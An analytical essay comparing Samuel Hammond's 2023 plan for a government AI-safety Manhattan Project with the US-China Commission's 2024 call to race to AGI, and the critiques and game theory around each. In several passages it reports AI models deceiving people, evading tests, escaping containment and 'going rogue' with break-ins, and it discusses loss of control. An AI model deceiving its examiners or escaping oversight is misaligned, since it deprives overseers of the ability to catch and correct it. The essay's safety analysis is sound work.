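# Two "Manhattan Projects" for AI: Samuel Hammond's safety plan and the US-China Commission's race to AGI

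## Hammond's 2023 proposal for a government AI safety project

The Manhattan Project was the secret crash US program that built the first nuclear bomb during the Second World War. Private firms took part, notably in enriching uranium, but the government planned, scheduled and coordinated the work, according to the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI*. Americans have since called for "a Manhattan Project" for many causes, and two such calls concern artificial intelligence. In May 2023 the economist Samuel Hammond proposed a government project to make advanced AI safe. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program to race to artificial general intelligence, as The Washington Times (2024) reported.

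Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend. Racing means speeding up development to beat a rival, with pressure to spend less on safety.

Hammond wrote his proposal in the spring of 2023, amid anxiety about AI. In March, OpenAI released GPT-4, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training more powerful systems for at least six months. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's most famous researchers, left Google to warn of an existential threat, and AI executives were meeting with officials in Washington. Salon's *Why we need a “Manhattan Project” for A.I. safety* (2023), a commentary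 from the same week as Hammond's proposal, opens with Hinton's departure and the Washington meetings and makes much the same demand as Hammond.

Before proposing the project, Hammond worked as an economist for the Canadian government and as director of social policy at the Niskanen Center, a think tank, according to a biography from his current employer, the Foundation for American Innovation (2026). He made the proposal in a Politico essay and expanded on it a week later in *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, which the Foundation for American Innovation posted on May 15, 2023.

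### What the project would do

Hammond thought time was short. He noted that in the two years to May 2023, the forecasting site Metaculus had moved its predicted date for a "weak" AGI, able to compete with a typical college-educated person on most tasks, from around 2040 to 2026. He concluded that the government did not have time for its usual interagency process and comment periods. In The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI and Institutional Disruption*, a rebroadcast of a 2023 interview with Gus Docker of the Future of Life Institute, he said he chose the Manhattan Project analogy partly for the kind of institution it called to mind. In the 1940s the government gave the people at the top a goal and let them work out how to reach it.

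Hammond gave the project five functions, one of which was coordination. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would disclose their plans in confidence and write common safety protocols, which would head off the arms race among them. He mocked the White House for convening the companies over "tea and biscuits" and wanted the government to compel them to join a public-private venture under officials from the Department of Energy or another civilian agency, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. He told Docker that the venture would also let rivals coordinate on safety without violating antitrust law.

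The project would also speed up the construction of government-owned data centers under the highest security. These would be air-gapped, with no physical connection to outside networks, so that a powerful model could not escape onto the internet. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) gives this part of the plan some support. It cites a RAND Corporation finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model.

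The project would also require participating companies to collaborate on safety and alignment research, and to use the secure facilities to train and test any model that posed a safety risk. Academics and other outside scientists would get testbeds for studying the inner workings of large models like GPT-4. The government would get a cloud platform for training models on its own sensitive data, which Hammond also saw as a hedge against runaway corporate power. He told Docker that OpenAI's nonprofit structure and Anthropic's public benefit trust looked like contingency plans for a company that builds AGI first and ends up with no real competitors.

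Hammond proposed three tiers for deciding what belongs in the joint project. He borrowed the idea from biology laboratories, which sort their work by hazard.

| Tier | Work in the tier | What companies could do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Low-risk research and products that use or extend existing large models | Carry on undisturbed |
| Orange | Medium-risk research, such as models incrementally more powerful than GPT-4 | Proceed if they disclose their plans confidentially, accept safety tests and outside audits, and keep the weights closed |
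| Red | High-risk research, including the largest training runs | Work only in secured, government-owned data centers under official oversight, and share a roadmap for the most powerful models |

Hammond compared the Red tier to gain-of-function research, in which biologists give an organism a dangerous trait, such as greater infectiousness, to study it. Green would have covered nearly every commercial AI product at the time, so the scheme would hardly have affected most companies. In *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, an interview from two weeks after the post, Wright (2023) summarized this part of Hammond's view as "Let a thousand GPT-4 (but not GPT-5) plug-ins bloom."

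Hammond left the boundaries between tiers to be negotiated with expert input. He suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a clear proxy for risk, and added that the threshold might have to come down as training became more efficient. A threshold fixed at the level of GPT-4, the strongest public model in May 2023, would have put every serious new model in Orange or Red within a few years, so the tiers would have needed constant revision to stay as permissive as he intended. The disclosure rules for Orange and Red work would apply to all AI companies under US jurisdiction, including those outside the venture.

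Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had endorsed a version of such tiers and wanted an international body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to enforce them. Hammond preferred to build the system in the United States first. He pointed out that the atomic agency goes back to the Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946, which grew out of the Manhattan Project.

### Why government money

Hammond put the cost of training GPT-4 at no more than $200 million and the cost of the Manhattan Project at $24 billion in today's dollars, or 120 times as much. (He gave Docker a figure of $26 billion.) He called the larger sum "pocket change" for the federal government, a sixth of what it lost to unemployment insurance fraud during the pandemic. He thought several billion dollars would be enough to train models that pushed the scaling laws (the patterns by which models improve with more computation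 and data) to their limit.

The comparison is between a whole wartime program and a single training run, so it shows only that the run was affordable. It is also dated. A commentator in the Las Vegas Review-Journal, writing around the start of Donald Trump's second term and also in favor of a safety-minded Manhattan Project, put spending on AI model training in 2024 alone at $200 billion. That figure seems too high for training alone and probably includes data centers generally, but a small fraction of it would exceed the several billion Hammond had in mind. His 2023 claim that only a government could afford to look so far ahead is therefore outdated.

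Hammond also thought the market would underfund interpretability research, which studies a model's internal parts to work out how it produces its outputs. He had two reasons. First, the work is labor-intensive, yet few researchers have unrestricted access to large models, and fewer still have the computing power for extensive tests. He called this a "basic market failure" and imagined most of the new data centers as, in effect, a jobs program for interpretability researchers. Second, a model built to be easy to understand may perform worse for the same money, and no company was rushing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one.

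To show how much work the field had left, Hammond cited an OpenAI experiment that used GPT-4 to write an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons received explanations that accounted for at least 80% of their behavior, and OpenAI's researchers found most of those neurons uninteresting. The interesting ones tended to have several functions, which researchers call polysemanticity. The method also needs a stronger model to explain a weaker one, and Hammond remarked that nobody would wait for GPT-8 before deploying GPT-6.

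The experiment Hammond chose shows that interpretability was hard in 2023, but it is weaker evidence that the market neglected the field, since a private company did the work. His argument about access is stronger, because it holds no matter how much the companies spend on their own staff. Hammond also worried that the project might crowd out small organizations already working on alignment, such as Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, and wanted them to help set its priorities or even run it.

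### Building dangerous models in order to study them

Hammond deliberately contrasted his safety plan with calls for a pause in AI development, writing that the wartime project had tried to master the atomic bomb rather than slow its development. He wanted the government to build models far more powerful than companies could then justify commercially, including some that it had reason to believe were dangerous, to learn what such models could do years before they became cheap enough for the market. He told Docker that a supercomputer is a way of borrowing from the future, to see what smartphones will be able to do 20 years later. He argued that only the government could "waste a bunch of money" on finding out.

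The Red tier would still have restrained private companies by preventing them from doing their largest training runs on their own premises. When Docker suggested that a merged project could slow capabilities work and put more into alignment, Hammond agreed. But he immediately moved on to the dangerous experiments and giant training runs, which are the reason for the Manhattan Project analogy in the written plan.

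He opposed a pause largely because he thought it was infeasible. Training costs were falling, and AGI would come anyway without an "implausible, world-wide crackdown." By the 2040s, he told Docker, a home computer would be able to train a GPT-5, and any safety regime that ignored the falling cost of computing would probably break down. He thought sweeping licenses would be worse than useless because they would burden open-source research and do nothing about bad actors.

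Cheap computing is a good argument against a permanent ban but a weak one against a six-month pause, whose supporters wanted time for safety work and did not expect the technology to go away. Hammond had another argument against the pause. He considered understanding of how powerful systems go wrong "immature at best" and expected it to improve through tests on larger models, which a pause would postpone. Anyone who thinks researchers can learn enough from existing models will reject this argument. The dispute has continued since the 2023 letter. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Anthropic, one of the companies Hammond wanted to enlist, has called for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development.

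Hammond acknowledged that a project that builds dangerous models to study them might produce the disaster it was set up to prevent. He granted that very large training runs risked a leap to the kind of superintelligence feared by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects such a system to kill everyone by default. Hammond still preferred to test for a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump from roughly human ability to something far beyond it, under controlled conditions where people might catch a hostile AI in the act. He argued that if alignment was as hard as Yudkowsky's followers believed, either humanity was "dead anyway" or the project would supply "a non-speculative basis for shutting it all down".

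The "dead anyway" reply assumes that somebody else would have built the same model at about the same time. That is fair for much of what companies already do, and Hammond used the point well in his Docker example. Microsoft had just released an open-source framework for AI agents, and if people were going to do such work regardless, it was better done behind an air gap. But he wanted the government to train models years before anyone else would have a reason to. For those models, the project would bring the danger forward, losing years in which alignment research might have advanced.

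Hammond also left out a third outcome, in which the dangerous model passes its tests. He hoped to provoke and observe deceptiveness, among other behaviors. But if a model deceives its examiners well enough, they will neither detect the danger nor have grounds for stopping, and they may release it with more confidence than before.

Hammond's fallback of shutting AI down would require something close to the worldwide crackdown he considered implausible. The two positions are compatible if hard evidence would change what governments are willing to do, which may well be what he meant by "non-speculative". He did not argue that evidence would have this effect.

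Interviewers have pressed Hammond on containment more than on any other part of the proposal. Docker said it would be a "tragic and ironic death for humanity" if an experiment to see whether AI would destroy us did destroy us. Hammond answered that leaks should be less likely than in biology, where a little blood on a shoe can carry a pathogen out of the building, because AI models "don't get caught in your respiratory system". He said compartments and air gaps could be much more robust. He also said some experiments could run inside virtual machines, so that a model that tried to escape would reach only a simulated world, and that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agreed such tests would be valuable.

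About two years later, Daniel Barcay of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the technology industry, objected that gain-of-function research involves hubris because researchers assume they can control the very trait that makes the organism dangerous. Hammond repeated his answer about the respiratory tract, and Barcay replied that models get into the economy and politics instead. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that some of their advanced models had gone rogue and committed break-ins. Both sides can use these disclosures, which count against easy assurances about containment but also suggest that the companies were doing hazardous work without the isolation Hammond had asked for. An air gap would remove a model's network route to its target, but it wouldn't stop the model from persuading or misleading people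 on its own side of the gap.

### What Hammond has said since

*Developing a National AI Strategy*, Hammond's comment to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, also points to his published case for a proactive approach to AI safety.

Hammond's fullest later discussion of the plan was in his interview with Barcay and Aza Raskin, published as the Center for Humane Technology's *The Narrow Path*. It dates from about mid-2025, judging by the tax bill and the proposed moratorium on state AI laws then before Congress. Hammond said his "zeroth order" recommendation was to do whatever it takes to keep the American and Western lead in AI. Barcay then brought up his call for a Manhattan Project as a way to hold that advantage, and Hammond corrected him, saying the piece was about a Manhattan Project for AI *safety*. He said he was critical of the idea that the federal government should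 build an AI in "some secret black site" with a five-gigawatt data center. He thought that would be very dangerous and also slow, since companies left to themselves would move much faster than the Department of Defense. He talked instead about international standards, permits for energy and data centers, and export controls on advanced chips.

Hammond's correction about safety is fair to his 2023 text, but his rejection of a secret site is harder to reconcile with it. In 2023 he had proposed that some of the government data centers be "top secret" and reserved for Red projects, and that companies use the Red tier to create and test the most powerful models to date. He had told Docker that he wanted the defense department involved. In his defense, he had also written that he did not expect anyone to perfect a superintelligence in the lab, and companies would have kept their commercial work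 outside the government facilities. He could say that he proposed a site for experiments and now objects to a site for manufacturing the nation's AI. But a rule that confines the largest training runs to government facilities means that the most advanced models get built there, whatever the purpose, and his 2025 complaint about speed would apply to that rule too. He seems to have changed his mind about part of the plan, or at least about how much frontier AI development he would put under government control.

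Hammond has also come to give the American lead a higher priority. His May 2023 post did not mention China, and the race he wanted to stop was among American companies. He cited the country's lead only as a reason to set up safety tiers at home before seeking an international agreement. A government could try to end the race among its own companies while racing other countries, but it would be in an awkward position if its own Red project found the grounds for stopping that Hammond had promised.

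Hammond had also become less enthusiastic about interpretability. His 2023 proposal would have used most of the new data centers mainly for interpretability research. Two years later, he doubted that anyone needed a full mechanistic understanding of a model to be confident of its behavior, and he argued that the biggest language models had in some ways become easier to align. Raskin countered that o3, a recent OpenAI model, deceived people more than its predecessors. Hammond did not think this problem was insurmountable. He still wanted more rigorous oversight of AI laboratories and more safety rules specific to AGI, along with a sweeping repeal of older regulation in most other sectors.

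*Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, Hammond's most recent statement, does not mention the 2023 plan. In it, he wrote on November 2, 2026 that frontier models are already superintelligent "by any commonsense definition". He uses the word for persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts in several respects, a lower bar than the usual one. He called the governance of such systems perhaps the most important policy question of the time. The dangers he listed include untested agents on government systems with secret loyalties to someone else, which bears on his earlier idea of AI for government use.

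## The Commission's 2024 recommendation to race to AGI

Eighteen months after Hammond's essay proposed a Manhattan Project for AI safety, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) recommended one to race to AGI. Congress created the Commission in October 2000 to report each year on how trade with China affects national security. Congressional leaders of both parties appoint its 12 members, who hold hearings and make recommendations but cannot make policy. In *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, Anna Tong of Reuters described the Commission as known for hawkish proposals.

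### What the Commission asked for

The first of the 32 recommendations in USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report, and they listed this recommendation first among the ten they considered most important. They also named two actions to start the program.

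The Commission recommended giving the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, along with the money to pay for them. Congress usually funds agencies one year at a time, which makes it hard for them to commit to purchases beyond the current budget. A data center takes years to pay off, so a company is more likely to build one if the government has already agreed to buy the computing power.

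The other was to have the secretary of defense give a "DX rating" to items in the AI ecosystem. DX is the highest defense priority rating, and a supplier that receives a DX-rated order has to fill it ahead of others. A chipmaker with a full order book would serve the project before its commercial customers. The commissioners did not list the items, and "ecosystem" could cover anything from processors to the transformers that connect a data center to the grid. A rating also doesn't increase the supply of chips, so moving one buyer up the queue makes others wait longer, possibly including the commercial customers of the same AI companies.

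The commissioners did not specify a budget, an agency to run the program, or an owner for the resulting system. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios in February 2025 that they had more or less left the design to the executive branch, which would have to work through contracts with AI companies. He described the original Manhattan Project and the Apollo program in the same way. By his account, the program would be a very large purchasing effort, with less government ownership than Hammond had wanted.

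The commissioners also left out safety. Their recommendation doesn't provide for alignment research or testing, and neither do the other 31. The report's technology chapter, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), treats AI safety mainly as a matter of diplomacy. In a short box, the commissioners describe China's attendance at the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023 and its closed-door talks with American officials in Geneva in May 2024, and complain that Beijing would not commit to limits on military AI. Elsewhere they cite experts who fear that AI could speed up a military crisis by encouraging hasty decisions, but they treat this chiefly as a reason Chinese leaders might hesitate to rely on AI.

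### The case for going first

Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who was then an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters, citing history, that countries that are first to exploit a period of rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. He said that China "is racing towards AGI" and that Americans had to take it extremely seriously. He also suggested faster permits for data centers, since energy was holding back the training of large models.

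Kuiken, who had proposed the idea to his fellow commissioners, made a more careful case to Axios. He had told them to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to count on the intelligence agencies to warn them. The interview came soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek startled American observers with R1, an efficient model close to the frontier. Randall Schriver, then the Commission's vice chair, said he would worry about complacency while China surged ahead.

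Kuiken defends an American AGI program as insurance against a Chinese one that might start without notice, so the argument does not depend on proof that China already has one. Chinese history gives it some support. The USCC chapter notes that China built an atomic bomb by 1964 through a national initiative called Project 596, and that later state programs helped produce what was for a time the world's fastest supercomputer. A government with that record could start late and still catch up. But an American program might provoke the Chinese program it was meant to guard against.

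### Is China racing to AGI?

In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published in Obsolete the day the report came out, the journalist Garrison Lovely attacked Helberg's claim. He found only a handful of references to AGI in the report's 793 pages, all in the passages recommending that the United States race to build it. He asked why the commissioners had not printed solid evidence that China was racing, if they had any, but he did not assert that China wasn't.

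Lovely thought China's published ambitions were more ordinary. Its 2017 national AI plan, usually cited for its goal of leading the world by 2030, set a target of 1 trillion renminbi for the AI industry. He found this only a little above commercial forecasts for the Chinese market, and far below what anyone would expect of an economy with AGI. He compared Helberg's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians campaigned on a Soviet lead that did not exist.

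When Lovely reposted the essay on a forum, a commenter who shared his alarm about a race still found the argument weak. The commenter argued that a 2017 plan was poor evidence of what Chinese leaders privately intended seven years later, after most people had revised their expectations of AI. Lovely replied that the Commission's failure to find evidence was fairly convincing evidence.

That depends on what the commissioners knew and could publish. They receive classified briefings, and some of what they learn goes into a classified annex, so the public report cannot settle the matter. Kuiken's defense makes secret proof less likely, though, because he probably would not have argued from the danger of being surprised if he had such proof.

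In the USCC chapter, the commissioners credit the United States with a lead over China in advanced chips, computing power and AI models. They cite an estimate that Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. They also cite Alibaba's chairman, who said in April 2024 that Chinese companies trailed their American peers in AI by at least two years.

Lovely also questioned the commissioners' grasp of the subject. The technology chapter refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and describes OpenAI, a company, as "a closed model". The commenter answered that people can get such details wrong and still be right that AGI would matter enormously, which seems fair.

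The definition of AGI is a more serious problem. The commissioners defined it as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that merely matched people in every domain would meet the first part of this definition but not the second, which comes close to defining superintelligence. The people running a program to acquire AGI need to know when they have acquired it, and human-level AI and superintelligence could be years apart and carry very different dangers. The Commission has not fixed the wording, which Ngor Luong (2026) repeated in *Two Loops*, a Commission staff paper.

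Lovely appended to his essay a comment by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who went further and said outright that there was no Chinese Manhattan Project and no race. Gwern relied on Steve Hsu's account of recent meetings with investors, officials and researchers in China. By this account, nobody there would spend a billion dollars on a single training run without orders from the top, and the leadership cared more about chips, Taiwan and demographics. Hsu's account also suggested that the Chinese were content to let Americans go first and then copy the result cheaply. This is second-hand testimony, but Hsu had long predicted that China would overtake the West in science and technology, so he had no obvious reason to play down its ambitions.

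Gwern also asked what the United States would do with a lead of a year or two. China would start its own program as soon as it saw that AGI was possible. In the meantime the United States could sabotage Chinese laboratories, bomb them, license the technology to Beijing or enjoy the economic growth. Gwern doubted that anyone had decided which to do. Helberg's argument is incomplete without an answer, because a short lead shifts the balance of power only if the United States uses it.

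Evidence from 2026 about Beijing's aims mostly favors Lovely and Gwern. Kyle Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers were not trying to achieve AGI and wanted to use AI as a general-purpose technology. Luong reached much the same view in her paper for the Commission. Chinese documents use "general AI" to mean broadly capable systems suited to aims such as higher manufacturing productivity, and Beijing expects to lead by adopting AI everywhere rather than by building a single breakthrough model.

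Spending figures support the same conclusion. Luong cites estimates that four American companies made at least $350 billion in AI capital investments in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion for China's major cloud providers, although another estimate put the Chinese figure at $98 billion. In her comparison of the year's top American and Chinese models, the American model took about 33 times as much computation to train.

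Luong left open whether Beijing prefers its strategy or follows it only because it is short of chips. If the shortage is the reason, China might start racing to AGI as soon as it had enough chips. Chinese policymakers and companies may also want different things. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers are competing on other kinds of progress because of both constraints on the industry and Beijing's priorities.

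China's position has changed more than its declared aims, and Kuiken was right to expect surprises. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese AI models, listed near-frontier performance among the reasons American businesses were adopting Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated from benchmark scores that the best of these, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The leading American laboratories also have stronger unreleased models, so China is further behind the real frontier. The gap still looks much smaller than the two years Alibaba's chairman admitted to in 2024.

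A country can get this close without racing to AGI. The House Homeland Security Committee found that much of China's apparent progress comes from extracting capabilities from American models, which is what a fast follower would do. If so, a faster American program would give the followers better models to learn from, and Gwern's year or two of supremacy might shrink to months. A secret government system would be harder to copy this way because outsiders couldn't query it, though they could still try to steal it.

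### Could anyone control the result?

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, objected to the race whether or not China took part. The day after the Commission published its report, he called an AGI race "a suicide race" in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (Tegmark, 2024). He reasoned that any system better than people at general problem-solving would also be better at AI research, and could therefore improve and copy itself at a terrifying rate. He argued that nobody knows how to control such a system or reliably give it human goals. A race would leave no time to find out, and would give both countries every incentive to hand decisions over to the AI, leaving neither in charge of what it had built.

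Tegmark overstated parts of his argument. He accused the commissioners of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that AGI is almost certainly controllable, but they had not discussed the matter. He also cited a warning from AI executives and researchers that AGI could cause human extinction, which is a much weaker claim than his own view that loss of control was "almost inevitable". His main point still holds. The commissioners assumed that the country that builds AGI will be able to use it, and if there is a substantial chance that this is false, the national security case for building it first is much weaker.

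When Axios asked Kuiken about the worry over loss of control, he answered that he would "take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week", and that people would have to confront risks along the way. His preference for democracy doesn't address the worry, because who controls AGI matters only if someone can control it. Confronting risks along the way is reasonable if AI improves slowly enough for engineers to catch failures in one model before they build the next. If Tegmark is right about the speed of self-improvement, there may be no time for that. The recommendation also set aside no money or authority for confronting the risks.

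Tegmark's alternative has a gap too, because his statement offered no way to restrain other countries. He wanted the United States to build "Tool AI", systems that would strengthen industry, science, health care and defense without becoming AGI. If the United States stopped there, China would not have to, and by his own reasoning an uncontrolled AGI from a Chinese laboratory would be as dangerous to Americans as one built in the United States.

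Judd Rosenblatt, chief executive of the technology company AE Studio, supported the project but wanted it to be safe. Writing in the Las Vegas Review-Journal, he agreed with the Commission about the urgency but argued that unaligned AI would threaten American sovereignty just as much as Chinese-built AI would. He wanted the project to spend heavily on neglected approaches to alignment, pursuing many at once to raise the odds of a breakthrough. He did not think this would slow the country down, because he believed the best alignment research also makes systems more capable.

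The recommendation is compatible with Rosenblatt's version. Contracts with AI companies "and others" could pay for alignment research, and Schriver told Axios that the administration was not "completely allergic to regulations". If alignment work improves capabilities, even a program racing to AGI would have reason to fund it. But the project would need a rule for which goal takes priority when a safety test would delay a training run. Rosenblatt thought that China had not made the investments it needed to compete and was mostly replicating Western advances. That would have been a good reason to put safety first, since a country with a comfortable lead has time to wait for a test, but the lead looked more comfortable when he wrote than it does now.

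### What became of the recommendation

Congress does not appear to have acted on the recommendation. When Kuiken and Schriver spoke to Axios, commissioners were still taking the report around to lawmakers and officials, and Congress was occupied with a budget bill. The Genesis Mission, a later government AI program also compared to the Manhattan Project, came from the White House. ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, a conversation with Kuiken and fellow commissioner Leland Miller, attributes Congress's blind spots to "alligators closest to the boat". Presumably this means lawmakers deal with the nearest threat first, and few of them would have considered AGI near in early 2025.

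The Commission's top recommendation in 2025 was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to ANI's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025), again unanimous, focuses mostly on manufacturing, supply chains, space and Taiwan. Its introduction mentions AI, alongside quantum computing, as a technology that could strengthen China's military and intelligence services.

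By August 2026 Kuiken himself, by then vice chair, was calling a national data strategy the Commission's most important recommendation, according to a Chinese news site's account of a Reuters story, 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026). AI was prominent again that November in USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), which has one chapter on data and another on the AI "stack", the layers of technology from chips to models.

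The AI proposals listed in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) do not include an AGI program. The commissioners wanted independent security assessments and time-limited permits for Chinese open-weight models in critical infrastructure and other sensitive uses. They also wanted companies that export advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales would not use up manufacturing capacity the United States needs. Like the DX rating, this proposal would put American needs first when chips are scarce.

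Two days later, the House Homeland Security Committee recommended building an American alternative to China's open-weight models, after finding that the United States had none that matched them on price and performance. Tegmark's reason for not racing was self-improving AI, which has meanwhile become central to Washington's debate over technology controls on China, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026.

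## Does racing to AGI serve the country that races?

The commissioners assumed the United States would be safer if it reached AGI first. Several critics have examined that assumption by considering only the interests of the country that races.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) traces the case for racing to four beliefs. One involves a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Hammond's plan and the Commission's depend on these beliefs to very different degrees.

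| Belief | Does the Commission's plan need it? | Does Hammond's plan need it? |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is feasible soon | Yes | Yes, or at least that dangerous models are coming soon |
| A country that alone controls AGI gains a decisive strategic advantage | Yes | No |
| National security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage | Yes | No |
| A rival is racing or is likely to | Yes, though Kuiken's insurance argument needs only a serious chance | No, though it assumes that companies would build such models anyway |

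Helberg spoke only of shifting the global balance of power, which is much less than world domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a race for a modest advantage has no finish line, just as nobody can win a race for GDP, and that the losers could catch up later. Unless the commissioners claim that AGI would bring world domination, they have a case for investing in AI but a poor one for an emergency program.

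The stronger claim is doubtful. A country with very advanced AI might dominate one that had only today's models, but it might not dominate a rival one step behind. Theft could keep the gap small. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which AI companies reach level two or three, and only level five would stop a determined attack by a well-resourced state.

Hammond believes that alignment researchers need more powerful models to study, which is also an argument for speed. Such models may become useful research assistants too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long with each generation of models before the next replaces it, so they get less safety work done at every level of capability. Tests for dangerous behavior also lose much of their value if nobody can stop a project that fails one.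 Hammond's plan does better than the Commission's on this point, because officials would oversee the largest training runs and could halt them.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman wrote *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) within weeks of the Commission's report, which they took as a sign that the racing view was gaining ground. They accept two of the racers' premises: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, understand this and care above all about survival. They argue that anyone who believes both should fear a race.

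Their first reason is that racing could lead to war. An AI that gave its owner a decisive advantage over a nuclear power would have to defeat that power's nuclear deterrent. China and Russia would therefore see an American project as a threat to their existence. They might decide that a limited cyber or conventional strike on data centers or chip plants is less dangerous than letting the project finish.

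The United States could avoid this danger if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, but then they would not be racing and it would have no reason to race either. It could try to keep the project secret, but that seems unlikely to work given the construction and electricity involved, and the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Its rivals might also hold off attacking because they expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody had time for safety. Espionage adds a dilemma, since rivals who can steal the work will keep up, while those who cannot steal it will have more reason to attack.

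Katzke and Futerman also connect the military advantage to loss of control. If AI improved gradually, other countries would keep pace or intervene, so the racers must expect a sudden leap, perhaps from AI that automates AI research. Engineers would have the least time to adapt their control methods during such a leap. If they lost control of the system, it would, by assumption, be able to defeat any army. This argument does not rely on an estimate of how likely loss of control is, though Tegmark called it almost inevitable.

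A system that obeyed its owners would still be dangerous at home. Whoever commanded it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over China. Katzke and Futerman doubt that liberal democracy, which the race is supposed to protect, would survive that concentration of power.

Katzke and Futerman pass too quickly over rivals who do not understand superintelligence, because such a rival could start late, as Kuiken feared. Their argument is also about superintelligence, while the Commission asked for AGI under a definition that blurs the two. They allow that a country might benefit from human-level AI by spreading it through the economy, whether or not that country built it first. If the commissioners meant human-level AI, the race they proposed would be less dangerous, but there would also be less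 reason for it.

*The Manhattan Trap* itself gives the best reply in favor of racing. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also estimates a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States stops, and it considers Chinese domination no better than extinction. It will then go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. But an agreement that cut the 20% chance to below 10% would reverse the decision, and Katzke and Futerman think such an agreement is possible because each country would prefer that neither build superintelligence.

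### How a risk of disaster changes the game

Game theorists call a situation like this a trust dilemma. Each side prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race. Advocates of racing tend to assume a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does.

Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. A country gets 3 if both hold back, 4 if it races alone, 0 if only the other races, and 1 if both race. If any race, whether by one country or both, also carries a 20% chance of a disaster worth −10 to each, racing alone is worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−10) = 1.2.

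| This country | The other country | Payoff with no risk of disaster | Payoff with a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Holds back | 4 | 1.2 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | −2 |
| Races | Races | 1 | −1.2 |

With no risk of disaster, racing is better whatever the other country does. Once the risk passes about 7%, holding back is better if the other country also holds back. At a 20% risk, holding back is better if the other country holds back (3 against 1.2), but racing is still better if the other country races (−1.2 against −2). At that risk, a country should hold back if it thinks the other is more than about 31% likely to do the same.

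Katzke and Futerman conclude that because a race would be so harmful, even far from perfect inspections could support an agreement. But the trust a country needs also depends on how much it fears losing. If holding back alone is as bad as the disaster (−10) and the other starting payoffs stay the same, the trust needed rises from 31% to about 83%. Katzke and Futerman assume that governments regard domination by a rival as a worst case, so their premises imply that verification must be better than they suggest.

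The illustration also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If a second racer raised the chance of disaster from 20% to more than about 27%, holding back would be better even against a rival who was certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no rival is certain to race and that racing makes a rival more likely to join in. They take no position on what to do if a rival were certain to race. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a game-theoretic study for RAND, Root (2026) found that adding shared risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

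### Would rivals sabotage the leader?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, criticize the Commission's recommendation by name and argue that no great power would let a rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. In their account, a threatened power would start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the rival's data centers. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The United States would probably respond too if Beijing were on the verge of superintelligence, a case they raise in *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a shorter version of the argument in Time.

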